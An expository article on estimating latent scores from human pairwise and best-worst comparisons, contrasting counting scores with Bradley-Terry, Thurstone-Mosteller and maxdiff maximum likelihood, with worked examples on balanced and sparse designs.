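# Estimating latent scores from human comparisons: maximum likelihood and best–worst counting on sparse, noisy annotations

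## Comparisons, latent scores and the ways to estimate them

Comparative judgment measures qualities that have no physical unit, such as how funny a joke is or how pleasant a word sounds. People compare two or more items and pick one, and a statistical procedure uses many such picks to estimate each item's latent score, or utility, an unobserved quantity assumed to underlie their choices. Psychologists have used this method since the 1920s. Market researchers and linguists adopted it later, and AI developers now use the same kind of data to train and rank language models.

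Two kinds of method turn people's choices into scores. One counts how often people chose each item. The other uses a formula for how likely each choice is, given the scores, to find the scores that best fit the choices. The two often agree when comparisons are plentiful and evenly spread, but which method a researcher uses can matter a good deal when comparisons are few, uneven or contradictory.

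### Why compare at all

The obvious alternative to comparisons is to ask each person to rate the item and average the ratings. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) describes several problems with this method. Annotators use the scale differently, so one gives a 7 where another gives an 8. The same annotator's ratings drift over time. Some annotators favor one region of the scale, often the middle. A scale with few steps forces annotators to give the same rating to items they would like to separate, while one with many steps overwhelms them. To measure the drift, Kiritchenko and Mohammad had the same workers rate 180 words and phrases twice, minutes to days apart, on a scale from −4 to 4. In 37% of cases the second rating differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average.

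Comparisons remove much of this because annotators don't have to decide what a 7 means. In the same experiment, three comparative judgments per term gave a ranking as repeatable as ten ratings per term did.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested the same idea more tightly by having the same experts judge the same items both ways. Fifteen experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), which alone could have made the comparison results more stable, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. *Modeling Image-Caption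 Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports that people agreed more and worked faster when they compared image captions than when they rated them.

Comparisons, however, carry no information about absolute level. Fifty dreadful paintings and fifty superb ones could produce the same table of wins. Zhao and colleagues therefore had to use the ratings again to place the results on the 1–5 scale, relying on paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on.

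### Pairs and best–worst sets

In the simplest format, an annotator sees two items and picks one. This becomes impractical as the number of items grows, because n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Six items make a manageable 15 pairs, but 72 items make 2,556. Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013) wanted to measure that many marketing journals in *An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling*.

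Best–worst scaling gets more comparisons out of each question. The annotator sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst on a given quality. Suppose the task is to pick the most and the least pleasant of the words love, soup, phone and mold. Someone who answers "love" and "mold" has put love above the other three, and soup and phone above mold. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only soup against phone undecided. Because the five results come from two decisions, they give less information than five separate judgments would. The format also assumes, as Louviere and colleagues state openly, that people pick the extremes of a set more reliably than they order its middle.

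### From scores to choices

An observer can give different answers about the same pair of items on different occasions. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) uses this inconsistency to measure how far apart the items are. Observers almost always put two items in the same order when their scores are far apart, but often reverse the order when the scores are close, so the frequency of reversals indicates the distance. If people always chose the item with the higher score, a single comparison would settle the order of each pair but reveal nothing about the distance between them.

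In random utility theory, item i makes an impression sᵢ + εᵢ each time a person judges it, where sᵢ is the item's latent score and εᵢ is random noise drawn anew each time. The person picks the item with the stronger impression. The theory can be used with different noise distributions, and two are most common.

In the Bradley–Terry model the probability that i beats j is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

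P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model the noise is normal, and the normal curve replaces the logistic one:

P(i beats j) = Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / (σ√2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each item's impression. This is Thurstone's simplest case, where the noise is independent between items and σ is the same for all of them.

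The Bradley–Terry formula also follows from noisy impressions if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that describes the largest of many random quantities. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount a psychological interpretation in which the noise tends towards the normal distribution if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, and in many cases towards the Gumbel if it is the strongest of them. They note that the two models usually give very similar fitted results, so researchers can use either without settling how impressions form.

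Best–worst sets need a model of two choices at once. The most common one is the maxdiff model, which Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, define formally. The probability of naming i as best and j as worst is proportional to the exponential of their score difference:

P(i best, j worst) = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ − sₗ)

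The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the set, so a set of four has twelve terms. If love has a score of 1, soup and phone have 0, and mold has −1, the answer "love best, mold worst" has a probability of about 34%, and the reverse answer has less than 1%. For a set of two items, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry with every score difference doubled.

All three formulas depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability, and the data cannot determine where zero lies. Researchers therefore pick a convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions making the scores sum to zero or setting one chosen item to zero. The unit is also arbitrary. Doubling both the scores and the spread of the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so a model has to fix the size of the noise. Thurstone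 used the noise as the unit, and the Bradley–Terry formula has a fixed noise size built in. A score of 2 in one dataset therefore need not mean the same as a score of 2 in another.

### From choices to scores

The estimation problem runs the other way: the choices are there and the scores are missing.

The counting score is a quick way to estimate an item's latent score. For best–worst sets, it is the number of times people chose the item as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. For pairs, it is wins minus losses, divided by comparisons. Both scores run from −1, for an item that always lost, to 1, for one that always won. Louviere and colleagues work through an example with six weekend destinations for residents of Sydney, in ten sets of three. Each destination appears five times, so one that a person picks as most likely four times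 and as least likely once scores (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. For one respondent, only the counts of worst choices separated the two least popular destinations.

Maximum likelihood estimation assumes a choice model. The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability that the model, with those scores, assigns to the observed choices. If the comparisons are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. We maximize it by adjusting the scores repeatedly until no change makes the observed choices more probable.

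Suppose A beat B in seven of ten comparisons. If their scores are equal, each result has probability 0.5, and the likelihood of all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010. If the scores differ enough that A wins 90% of the time, the likelihood is 0.9⁷ × 0.1³, or about 0.0005. The likelihood peaks at about 0.0022, where A wins 70% of the time. This corresponds to a score difference of log(7/3), or 0.85, under Bradley–Terry, and 0.74 under Thurstone–Mosteller, measured in standard deviations of each item's noise. The counting scores of A and B are 0.4 and −0.4. All three methods summarize the same ten answers, but on different scales, so comparing the raw numbers directly would be meaningless.

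With many items, the calculation needs a computer because each item's score depends on its opponents' scores. Fang and colleagues point out that standard analyses assume that the outcomes are independent and that the choice of which items to compare is unrelated to how good the items are.

Two additions to maximum likelihood matter when data are sparse. A prior specifies which scores are plausible before anyone looks at the choices, and it usually pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. Item features, such as the words in a joke, let an estimator use information from similar items and score items that nobody has compared. A reward model, the network that supplies scores in much AI training, relies most heavily on item features.

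### Origins, and a tangle of names

Thurstone published his law in 1927. A year later, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced what is now called the Bradley–Terry model to rate chess players from tournaments in which not everyone had played everyone else. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* calls Zermelo's paper far ahead of its time and describes the field as mostly dormant for the next 25 years. Interest revived with Frederick Mosteller's 1951 papers on Thurstone's method and with Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952.

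Best–worst scaling came much later, and the task existed before any theory for it. In *Introduction and overview of the book*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the method, Louviere, Flynn and Marley (2015) recount that Jordan Louviere made up a small best–worst exercise for a doctoral student at the University of Alberta in 1987. When she asked how it worked, he told her that he had no idea. His first published application, with Adam Finn in 1992, measured public concern about food safety. The formal theory came in a 2005 paper with the mathematical psychologist Tony Marley, who had written about choices of the superior and the inferior option as early as 1968.

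The terms "best–worst scaling" and "MaxDiff" each have several meanings. "Best–worst scaling" first meant Louviere's format, but it came to include models of how people answer, such as maxdiff, and, in language-processing papers, the counting rule as well. Simpson, Do Dinh and colleagues (2019) explain the first two meanings in *Predicting Humorousness and Metaphor Novelty with Gaussian Process Preference Learning*, then write that "we refer to the counting procedure as BWS". When their abstract concludes that another method outperforms best–worst scaling on sparse data, it is therefore referring to the counting rule, though a reader could easily think it means the format. They also applied the counting rule to jokes that annotators had compared in ordinary pairs. Some authors use "MaxDiff" for the format and others for the counting rule. Researchers can fit the maxdiff model to best–worst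 answers or simply count them, so a paper's label alone does not show which estimator it tested.

### Who meets whom

The pattern of comparisons matters as much as their number. This pattern can be drawn as a comparison graph, in which each item is a point and a link joins two points if somebody has compared those items.

A design is balanced if every pair, or every set of the size in use, comes up equally often, as in a round-robin tournament. Market researchers often use a balanced incomplete block design instead, which includes only some of the possible sets but still shows every item equally often and every pair of items together equally often. The Sydney survey had this property, with each destination appearing alongside each of the others exactly twice.

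Large annotation projects cannot compare every pair of items. Their data are sparse when each item has been compared with only a small share of the others. Zhao and colleagues covered about half of the possible pairs in each genre (612 of 1,225), but the share can be much smaller. In the humour dataset of Simpson and colleagues, each of 4,030 short texts was compared with 14 others, or about one in 290. The sentiment study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad placed each of 3,207 terms in eight sets of four, so a term appeared with at most 24 of the other 3,206.

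Ranking all the items requires a connected graph, in which a chain of comparisons links any item to any other. If a collection of jokes falls into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data can't be used to rank one group against the other. Finite maximum likelihood estimates under Bradley–Terry require a stronger condition, which Hamilton and colleagues quote from a 1957 paper by Lester Ford: however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other.

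### Why labels contradict each other

Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 60 choose A. At least three different stories produce that result.

When 60 of 100 people choose A over B, the split could have several causes. One is momentary error, which Thurstone had in mind. Everyone finds A slightly better, but the difference is small and impressions fluctuate, so any one person might answer differently tomorrow. Another is carelessness. Perhaps 20 people looked properly and all chose A, while the other 80 clicked at random and split evenly. A third is a real difference of opinion, in which case each person would give the same answer every time.

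The count is the same in all three cases, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same score difference, about 0.4, but that difference means something very different in each. In the first case it describes a small gap in quality, in the second it badly understates a gap that every attentive person sees, and in the third there is no common gap to describe. Thurstone recognized the problem in the third case. For a single observer, he made normal noise part of the definition of the scale, but for a group he treated it as an assumption, which is safe as long as the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements of an item. Fang and colleagues review mixture models, which give each hidden subpopulation its own set of scores, and describe them as notoriously difficult to analyze.

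Extra data can help to distinguish momentary error, carelessness and differences of opinion. Asking the same people again exposes momentary error, because their answers change. Check questions with clear answers expose careless annotators. Kiritchenko and Mohammad discarded all the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% of these questions right. Disagreement that remains after both checks is probably a difference of opinion. However, many datasets hold only one answer per person per pair, and an estimator that uses only wins and losses cannot separate the three causes.

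### Yardsticks

The most direct way to test an estimator is to measure its error against the true scores. This is possible only in simulations, where a researcher sets the true scores, generates choices from them and compares the resulting estimates with the true scores. Because the scores' zero and unit are arbitrary, the researcher must first put both sets on the same scale.

Rank correlation avoids that step by using only the order of the scores. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. An estimator can therefore get a perfect rank correlation even if every gap between its scores is wrong.

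Real annotations come without true scores, so the usual substitute is split-half reliability. To measure it, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related*, divided the answers to each best–worst question into two bins, computed a score for every item from each bin separately, and took the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. The average correlation over 1,000 repetitions was 0.84 for their 5,500 sentence pairs. Reliability can be high even when annotators disagree on some questions. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016), *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling*, about 80% of individual answers matched the majority answer, but the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.98 or more because individual departures from the majority largely cancel out over many questions.

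Split-half reliability measures repeatability, which is a weaker property than accuracy. A bias that all annotators share will appear in both halves and raise the reliability. An estimator that responds little to the annotations will also raise it. For example, a procedure that ranked words alphabetically would score 1 because it would produce the same ranking from both halves.

Some studies therefore use the scores from a complete dataset as the reference and test how well an estimator recovers them from a fraction of the labels. Simpson and colleagues produced their reference scores for humour by applying the counting rule to all their labels. The quality of the full dataset limits the quality of such reference scores, which may also favour the estimator that produced them.

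## When counting and maximum likelihood give the same ranking

Reference scores made by counting can favour the counting rule only where counting and maximum likelihood disagree. If people have compared every pair of items equally often, counting and a Bradley–Terry fit rank the items identically, whatever the votes were, and differ only in how far apart they place them. A similar result holds for best–worst sets under the maxdiff model, though its condition is much harder to meet.

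### The likelihood equations for pairs

Write nᵢⱼ for the number of comparisons between items i and j, and Wᵢ for the total number of comparisons that i won. The Bradley–Terry formula has an equivalent form:

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

The logarithm of this probability is sᵢ − log(exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)), so each win for i adds that amount to the logarithm of the likelihood. Adding up all the votes gives

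log L = Σ Wᵢsᵢ − Σ nᵢⱼ log(exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

where the first sum runs over items and the second over pairs. The votes enter only through the first sum, and only as win totals. The second sum depends on which comparisons took place and not on who won them. Once the design is fixed, two datasets with the same win totals must therefore produce the same scores, even if the individual results were quite different. Statisticians call a summary with this property sufficient.

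At the maximum, a small change in any one score leaves the likelihood flat. Setting the slope with respect to sᵢ to zero gives one equation per item:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ P(i beats j)

The right-hand side is the average number of wins item i would have if the fitted scores were correct. Maximum likelihood therefore adjusts the scores until every item's expected wins equal its observed wins.

Suppose ten people vote on each pair of three items. A beats B 7 times, A beats C 8 times and B beats C 6 times, which gives A 15 wins, B 9 and C 6. Solving the equations with C's score fixed at 0 gives A a score of about 1.33 and B about 0.44. With these scores, A should beat B 7.09 times, A should beat C 7.91 times and B should beat C 6.09 times. These expected wins differ slightly from the actual votes on each pair, but each item's expected total still matches its actual total of 15, 9 or 6.

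Suppose three votes change, so that A beats B 8 times, A beats C 7 times and B beats C 7 times. The totals are still 15, 9 and 6, so the scores are still 1.33, 0.44 and 0. The model fits worse, though, because each pair's result is now about one vote away from its expected value. Win totals are enough to estimate the scores if the Bradley–Terry model is right, but checking the model requires the results for each pair.

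### Why the normal curve is different

Win totals are sufficient because Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function, which makes the log-odds that i beats j equal to sᵢ − sⱼ. This difference has one part for i and one for j, so the parts for i from all its comparisons combine into the single term Wᵢsᵢ in the log-likelihood.

Under Thurstone–Mosteller the log-odds are log(Φ(d)/Φ(−d)), where d is the score difference divided by σ√2. This expression does not split, so each win stays attached to the pair that produced it. The likelihood equation for item i becomes

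Σⱼ h(dᵢⱼ) (wᵢⱼ − nᵢⱼΦ(dᵢⱼ)) = 0

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, and h(d) = φ(d)/(Φ(d)Φ(−d)), where φ(d) is the height of the normal curve at d. The bracket is again observed wins minus expected wins, but each pair now has its own weight, which is 1.60 for two items with equal scores, 1.81 at d = 1 and 2.43 at d = 2. For the logistic function, the weight is the same at every distance and cancels out. The normal curve has thinner tails than the logistic, so an upset between distant items is much less probable under it and has a larger effect on the estimated scores.

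In the three-item example, changing the three votes reduces A's Thurstone–Mosteller lead over C only slightly, from about 1.16 to about 1.14 standard deviations of each item's noise, and leaves the Bradley–Terry lead unchanged.

The choice between Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller can reverse a close ranking. Suppose 200 people vote on each pair. B beats A by 121 to 79, A beats C by 180 to 20, and B beats C by 140 to 60. B has 261 wins and A has 259, so Bradley–Terry puts B first. Thurstone–Mosteller puts A first because it gives more weight to A's unexpectedly large margin over the distant C than to B's narrower win over A. The result below therefore holds for Bradley–Terry but not for every model with latent scores.

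### Why balance makes the rankings identical

Suppose people have compared every pair of n items exactly m times. The likelihood equation for item i is then

Wᵢ = m Σ P(i beats j), summed over all j other than i

The sum covers slightly different opponents for each item, since no item meets itself. Adding m/2 to both sides fixes this. It amounts to giving each item m imaginary comparisons with itself, half of them won:

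Wᵢ + m/2 = m Σ P(i beats j), now summed over all n items

The right-hand side is a function f(sᵢ), which is the same for every item because every item now faces the same n opponents equally often. It rises with sᵢ because a higher score raises the chance of beating each opponent. So an item with more wins has a higher fitted score, and items with equal wins have equal fitted scores. The counting score, (2Wᵢ − m(n − 1))/(m(n − 1)), also rises with Wᵢ and differs between items only through Wᵢ. Both estimators therefore rank the items by wins.

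The argument holds only if the likelihood has a finite maximum, which requires Ford's condition that no group of items has won every comparison against the rest. The design must also be balanced. In an unbalanced design, each item has its own function f, so nine wins against strong opponents can imply a higher score than nine wins against weak ones.

The theorem guarantees only the same order, but the spacing is often similar too. In the ten-vote example, the win rates are 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30, so the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C. The gaps between the fitted scores are 0.89 and 0.44, also almost exactly two to one. The spacing is similar because the logistic function is nearly straight around its middle. If it were exactly straight, a balanced design would make win rates and fitted scores exactly proportional, apart from the choice of zero. The proportion breaks down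 as the scores spread out and the curve flattens.

### The same result for any set of preferences

The proof does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. It uses the fitted probabilities, which follow the model by construction, and the observed totals, whatever process produced them.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the version for a whole population. They imagine that the share of people who prefer i to j is known exactly for every pair, and that each item can have any score at all. Opponents come from a fixed pool, and an item drawn against itself counts as a tie. The Borda score of an item is then the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn opponent. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century. Setting the slope of the likelihood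 to zero gives

Borda(i) = average over opponents j of P(i beats j)

where the probability on the right is the fitted one. As before, the right-hand side is one increasing function of sᵢ, shared by all the items, so the fitted scores and the Borda scores give the same order. The pool need not be uniform. Some items can come up more often than others, provided every item meets opponents from the same pool.

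The two rankings must also agree when no set of scores could produce the preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Every item has a Borda score of 0.5, and maximum likelihood gives all three the same score, so both methods rank them as tied. But the fitted model predicts a 50% preference in every pair, when the true figure is 60%. When a population is divided, identical rankings are therefore not evidence that the fitted scores describe anyone's preferences.

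Halpern and colleagues call the history of the result "long and somewhat fragmented". The equation appears in Zermelo's work on chess tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford. Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it for round-robin and incomplete tournaments. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model generated the probabilities. Lowell Bruce Anderson and three co-authors came closest to the general statement in 2009, in a paper on the relation between Borda voting and Zermelo's method. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated it in 2024 for language models trained on human feedback.

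When preparing such training data, many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single label for the majority's choice, which changes what the theorem implies. A Bradley–Terry fit to those labels ranks items by the number of majority contests they won, which Halpern and colleagues identify as a different voting rule, Copeland's. Margins no longer matter, so a 51 to 49 win counts as much as a 99 to 1 win. In the ten-vote example, A would win both its contests, B one and C none. The order stays the same, but an unrestricted fit would not produce finite scores, because A would never have lost.

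### Best–worst sets

The maxdiff model has likelihood equations of the same kind. Let bᵢ be the number of times people chose item i as best and wᵢ the number of times they chose it as worst. Each answer "i best, j worst" adds sᵢ − sⱼ to the logarithm of the likelihood and subtracts a term that depends only on which items were in the set. In total,

log L = Σ (bᵢ − wᵢ)sᵢ − Σ N(X) log Z(X)

where N(X) is the number of times people answered about the set X, and Z(X) is the sum in the denominator of the maxdiff formula. The answers enter only through the differences bᵢ − wᵢ. At the maximum, each item's observed best-minus-worst count equals its expected one.

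Louviere and colleagues credit the 2005 paper by Marley and Louviere with showing that these counts are sufficient, and conclude that researchers can simply use the counts and skip the regression. That conclusion goes slightly further than the mathematics supports. Sufficiency means that the counts contain everything the model needs to estimate the scores, but the counts are not themselves estimates on the model's scale, and fitting the model still requires accounting for the design.

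Sufficiency also means that the maxdiff model can give the same score to an item that divides people and one that leaves them indifferent. If 100 people chose an item as best and 100 chose it as worst, its difference is zero, the same as for an item that nobody chose as either. The model gives these two items the same score if they appeared in the same sets.

The rankings match exactly if every possible set of the given size appears equally often. Take two items i and j, with sᵢ greater than sⱼ. In a set that contains both, i is more likely than j to be chosen as best and less likely to be chosen as worst, so its expected difference is larger. Each set that contains i but not j can be paired with the set in which j replaces i and the other members stay the same. Raising one member's score while the others stay fixed makes it more likely to be chosen as best and less likely to be chosen as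 worst, so i has a larger expected difference in its set than j has in the paired set. Both sets appear equally often, so i has the larger expected difference summed over all sets. At the maximum of the likelihood, each item's expected difference equals its observed difference, so i's observed difference is also larger.

Few surveys can meet this condition. Six items make 20 possible sets of three, and 72 items make 1,028,790 possible sets of four. A balanced incomplete block design, such as the Sydney survey's use of ten of those 20 sets, shows every pair of items together equally often but does not include a twin for every set.

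For example, seven items can be arranged in seven sets of three so that every pair appears together exactly once. Let A and B both have a true score of 0, C and D a score of 1.39, and E and F a score of 0.69. A and B share one set with the seventh item, G, where they are equally likely to be chosen as best or worst. A's other two sets are {A, C, D} and {A, E, F}, and B's are {B, C, E} and {B, D, F}. Both items meet the same four opponents in these sets, but in different combinations. Over those two sets, the maxdiff model gives A an expected best-minus-worst difference of −1.143 and B one of −1.135. On average, counting would place B very slightly ahead of A, even though their true scores are equal.

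The discrepancy is small because, when scores are close together, an item's expected best-minus-worst difference in a set of k items is roughly 2/(k − 1) times the gap between its score and the set's average score. Each item contributes separately to that average, so it is enough for every pair of items to appear together equally often. The squared terms in the approximation cancel because reversing the sign of every score swaps best and worst, so the first errors are cubic. Agreement is therefore very close for items of similar quality, and looser when a few items are far better or worse than the rest. Marley and colleagues caution that their theorems about the maxdiff model assume choice probabilities for every possible subset, which block designs do not supply. They note that connecting the theorems to such designs would take further theoretical work.

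### Stretching the counts

Counting scores cannot go beyond −1 and 1, while latent scores have no limits. The counting scale must therefore compress the extremes. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2014), in *Best-Worst Scaling in analytical closed-form solution*, offer a formula that approximates the fitted scores without any iterative fitting. If c is an item's counting score, written s in some accounts, its estimated latent score is

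log[(1 + c)/(1 − c)]

The formula is exact in one simple case under the maxdiff model. Put an item with score s in a set with three others that all have a score of 0. Of the 12 possible answers, three name the item as best, each with a weight of exp(s), and three name it as worst, each with a weight of exp(−s). The other six have a weight of 1. The probability of best minus the probability of worst is then

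c = (3exp(s) − 3exp(−s)) / (3exp(s) + 3exp(−s) + 6) = (exp(s) − 1) / (exp(s) + 1)

Solving for s gives Lipovetsky and Conklin's formula. Real opponents have different scores, so in practice the result is an approximation.

For small c the formula is close to 2c, because log(1 + c) is close to c and log(1 − c) is close to −c. It leaves the straight line slowly at first and then quickly:

| Counting score c | Twice the counting score | Closed-form score |
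|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 2.94 |

The closed-form score increases with the counting score c when c is below 1, so the two scores give the same ranking. An item that people chose as best every time has c = 1 and no finite closed-form score.

The formula also works for pairs when an item's opponents all have a score of 0. In the ten-vote example, it gives gaps of 1.30 and 0.65, while the fitted gaps are 0.89 and 0.44. The ratio between the gaps is right, but both are almost 50% too large. An item is never its own opponent, so A's opponents are worse than average and C's are better. This effect is large with only three items but nearly disappears in a long list.

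A marketing study shows the compression in real data. In Lipovetsky and Conklin's *MaxDiff Adjusted to Items Non-Availability and Network Effects*, 3,062 respondents each answered ten questions about sets of four items drawn from a list of 17. The counts appear in *Analytical Estimation of a Multinomial Logit Model for Best-Worst Scaling*, a help page for the R package bwsTools. The leading item appeared 7,144 times and was chosen as best 5,218 times and as worst 113 times, for a counting score of 0.71. The second item scored 0.54, the third 0.24 and the seventh 0.06. The step from first to second (0.175) is therefore about as large as the step from third to seventh (0.180). Under the closed form, these steps are 0.59 and 0.37.

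The difference matters for predicting choices. Lipovetsky and Conklin convert each score to a share by taking its exponential and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all items. The leader gets 25.7% and the runner-up 14.3%, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Using doubled counting scores instead, as if the straight line held over the whole range, would give a ratio of only 1.4 to 1.

Some summaries of the counts change the order. Louviere and colleagues also list the square root of the ratio of best to worst choices. In the same data, the third item had 2,704 best choices and 1,010 worst, the fifth had 2,307 and 772, and the two items appeared almost equally often. The third item ranks above the fifth by the best-minus-worst difference but below it by the ratio. Under the maxdiff model, only the difference contains information about the scores.

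In *A formal and empirical comparison of two score measures for best–worst scaling*, Marley, Islam and Hawkins (2016) compared the closed form with the normalized best-minus-worst score. They concluded that the maxdiff model gives a rationale for both, and that the closed form fitted the aggregate choices better in several datasets. Since the two scores rank items identically, the better fit must come from how the closed form spaces them. This favors the closed form for predicting how often people will choose an item, but not for deciding which item ranks first.

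For some purposes, even the spacing between scores makes little difference. In *When is best-worst best?*, Hollis and Westbury (2018) collected best–worst judgments of 1,040 words on four qualities, tried five scoring rules on each, and selected the rule whose scores correlated most strongly with the time people take to recognize a word. They selected the closed form for concreteness, and a rule that updates each word's value after every judgment for pleasantness, emotional intensity and the age at which people learn the word. The margins were so small that they thought any of the five rules would have been adequate. The closed-form concreteness scores had a standard deviation of 0.73 around a mean near zero. At one standard deviation above the mean, doubling the counting score would have given a value only about 5% away from the closed-form score, so counting had compressed the scores of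 most words only slightly.

The closed form uses only each item's totals and does not correct for which opponents the item met. *Calculating Aggregate Scores*, a tutorial for the same R package, therefore warns that the function assumes a balanced incomplete block design. For a list of around 150 items, where such a design would be too much work for any one participant, the tutorial suggests Elo ratings, a method from chess that updates the scores after each result.

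## What few or uneven comparisons do to each estimator

Counting ignores which opponents an item faced. This does not affect the ranking in a balanced design, but such a design is practical for few large projects. When some items face stronger opponents than others, counting can rank them wrongly no matter how many votes are collected. Maximum likelihood corrects for the strength of the opponents, but its scores can be very uncertain and are sometimes infinite.

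### Strong and weak opponents

Suppose four jokes are compared in three pairs, with ten votes on each pair. S, a strong joke, beats W, a weak one, 9 times. Joke A is compared only with S and wins 4 times. Joke B is compared only with W and wins 6 times. Counting ranks B above A because B wins 0.6 of its comparisons and A wins 0.4.

A Bradley–Terry fit reverses that order because it accounts for the strength of each joke's opponent. A lost more often than B did, but A's opponent, S, was a much better joke than B's opponent, W. The three pairs form a chain, A–S–W–B, so the fit can match every result exactly, and the odds multiply along the chain. A's odds against S are 2 to 3, S's odds against W are 9 to 1, and W's odds against B are 2 to 3. The product is 4, so A should beat B 80% of the time, and their scores differ by log 4, or 1.39.

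Even with a thousand votes per pair in the same proportions, counting would still rank B first. As Fang and colleagues describe, this happens because counting adds up each item's own results and ignores indirect comparisons along paths in the graph.

The indirect evidence is weak, though. If one item beats another with probability p, the score difference estimated from n votes on the pair has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). With ten votes per pair, the variances for the three links in the chain are 0.42, 1.11 and 0.42. They sum to 1.94, which gives a standard error of 1.39, as large as A's lead. The votes therefore favor A but are far too few to establish that A scores higher. A hundred votes per pair would cut the standard error to 0.44.

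### The luck of the draw

Choosing pairs at random gives no item a hard draw on purpose, but some items will get one by chance. Suppose an item meets d randomly drawn opponents and receives r votes against each. Let p be its probability of beating an opponent, which varies from one opponent to the next. The variance of the item's win rate is then

Var(p)/d + E[p(1 − p)]/(dr)

The first term reflects chance in which opponents an item is compared with, and the second reflects chance in the votes. Collecting more votes on the same pairs reduces only the second term.

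If an item has a score of 0 and its possible opponents are equally likely to have a score of +1.5 or −1.5, it beats the strong ones 18% of the time and the weak ones 82% of the time. Its probability p of beating an opponent therefore has a variance of 0.101, and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.149. The standard error of its win rate is about 0.097 when 70 votes are spread over 14 opponents and about 0.060 when they are spread over 70.

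Comparing this error with that of maximum likelihood requires putting it on the scale of the latent scores. Raising this item's score by 0.1 raises its expected win rate by about 0.015, so an error of 0.015 in the win rate corresponds to an error of about 0.1 in the score. The last column below assumes that the opponents' scores are known.

| Votes on the item | Standard error of the win rate | Same error in score units | Standard error of maximum likelihood |
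|---|---|---|---|
| 14 opponents, 5 votes each | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 70 opponents, 1 vote each | 0.060 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 14 opponents, 500 votes each | 0.085 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

With 14 opponents, collecting a hundred times as many votes barely improves counting, because most of its error comes from which opponents were drawn. Maximum likelihood does equally well with either arrangement of the seventy votes, because it accounts for each opponent's strength. Real projects have to estimate the opponents' scores from the same votes, so their results would be somewhat worse than those in the last column.

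A simulation with estimated opponents gave a similar result. In *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017) generated votes on 200 items and varied the share of pairs compared and the number of votes per pair. The largest error of the likelihood estimates hardly changed when the total number of votes stayed the same. But the scores were so close together that the best possible item would beat the worst possible one only two times in three, so the draw mattered less than it does in the table.

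Counting also produces ties. An item that appears in eight best–worst sets has a best-minus-worst count between −8 and 8, so only 17 scores are possible. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had 3,207 terms with eight appearances each, which puts an average of 189 terms on each possible score, with more near the middle. With pairs, eight comparisons per item allow only nine scores. Maximum likelihood separates most of these ties by giving a higher score to the item with the stronger opponents, but the resulting order is close to random unless the opponents' scores are estimated well.

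### When the likelihood has no maximum

An item that has won every comparison has an infinite maximum likelihood score, because raising its score always makes the observed results more probable. An item that has lost every comparison has a score of minus infinity for the same reason. A program that maximizes the likelihood step by step will still stop and report a large number, but that number depends on the program's stopping rule.

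Finite maximum likelihood estimates exist exactly when the data meet Ford's condition, which requires that each group has at least one win over the other however the items are split into two groups. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives an equivalent condition. For any two items i and j, a chain of wins must lead from i to j, meaning that i beat some item, that item beat another, and so on until one beat j.

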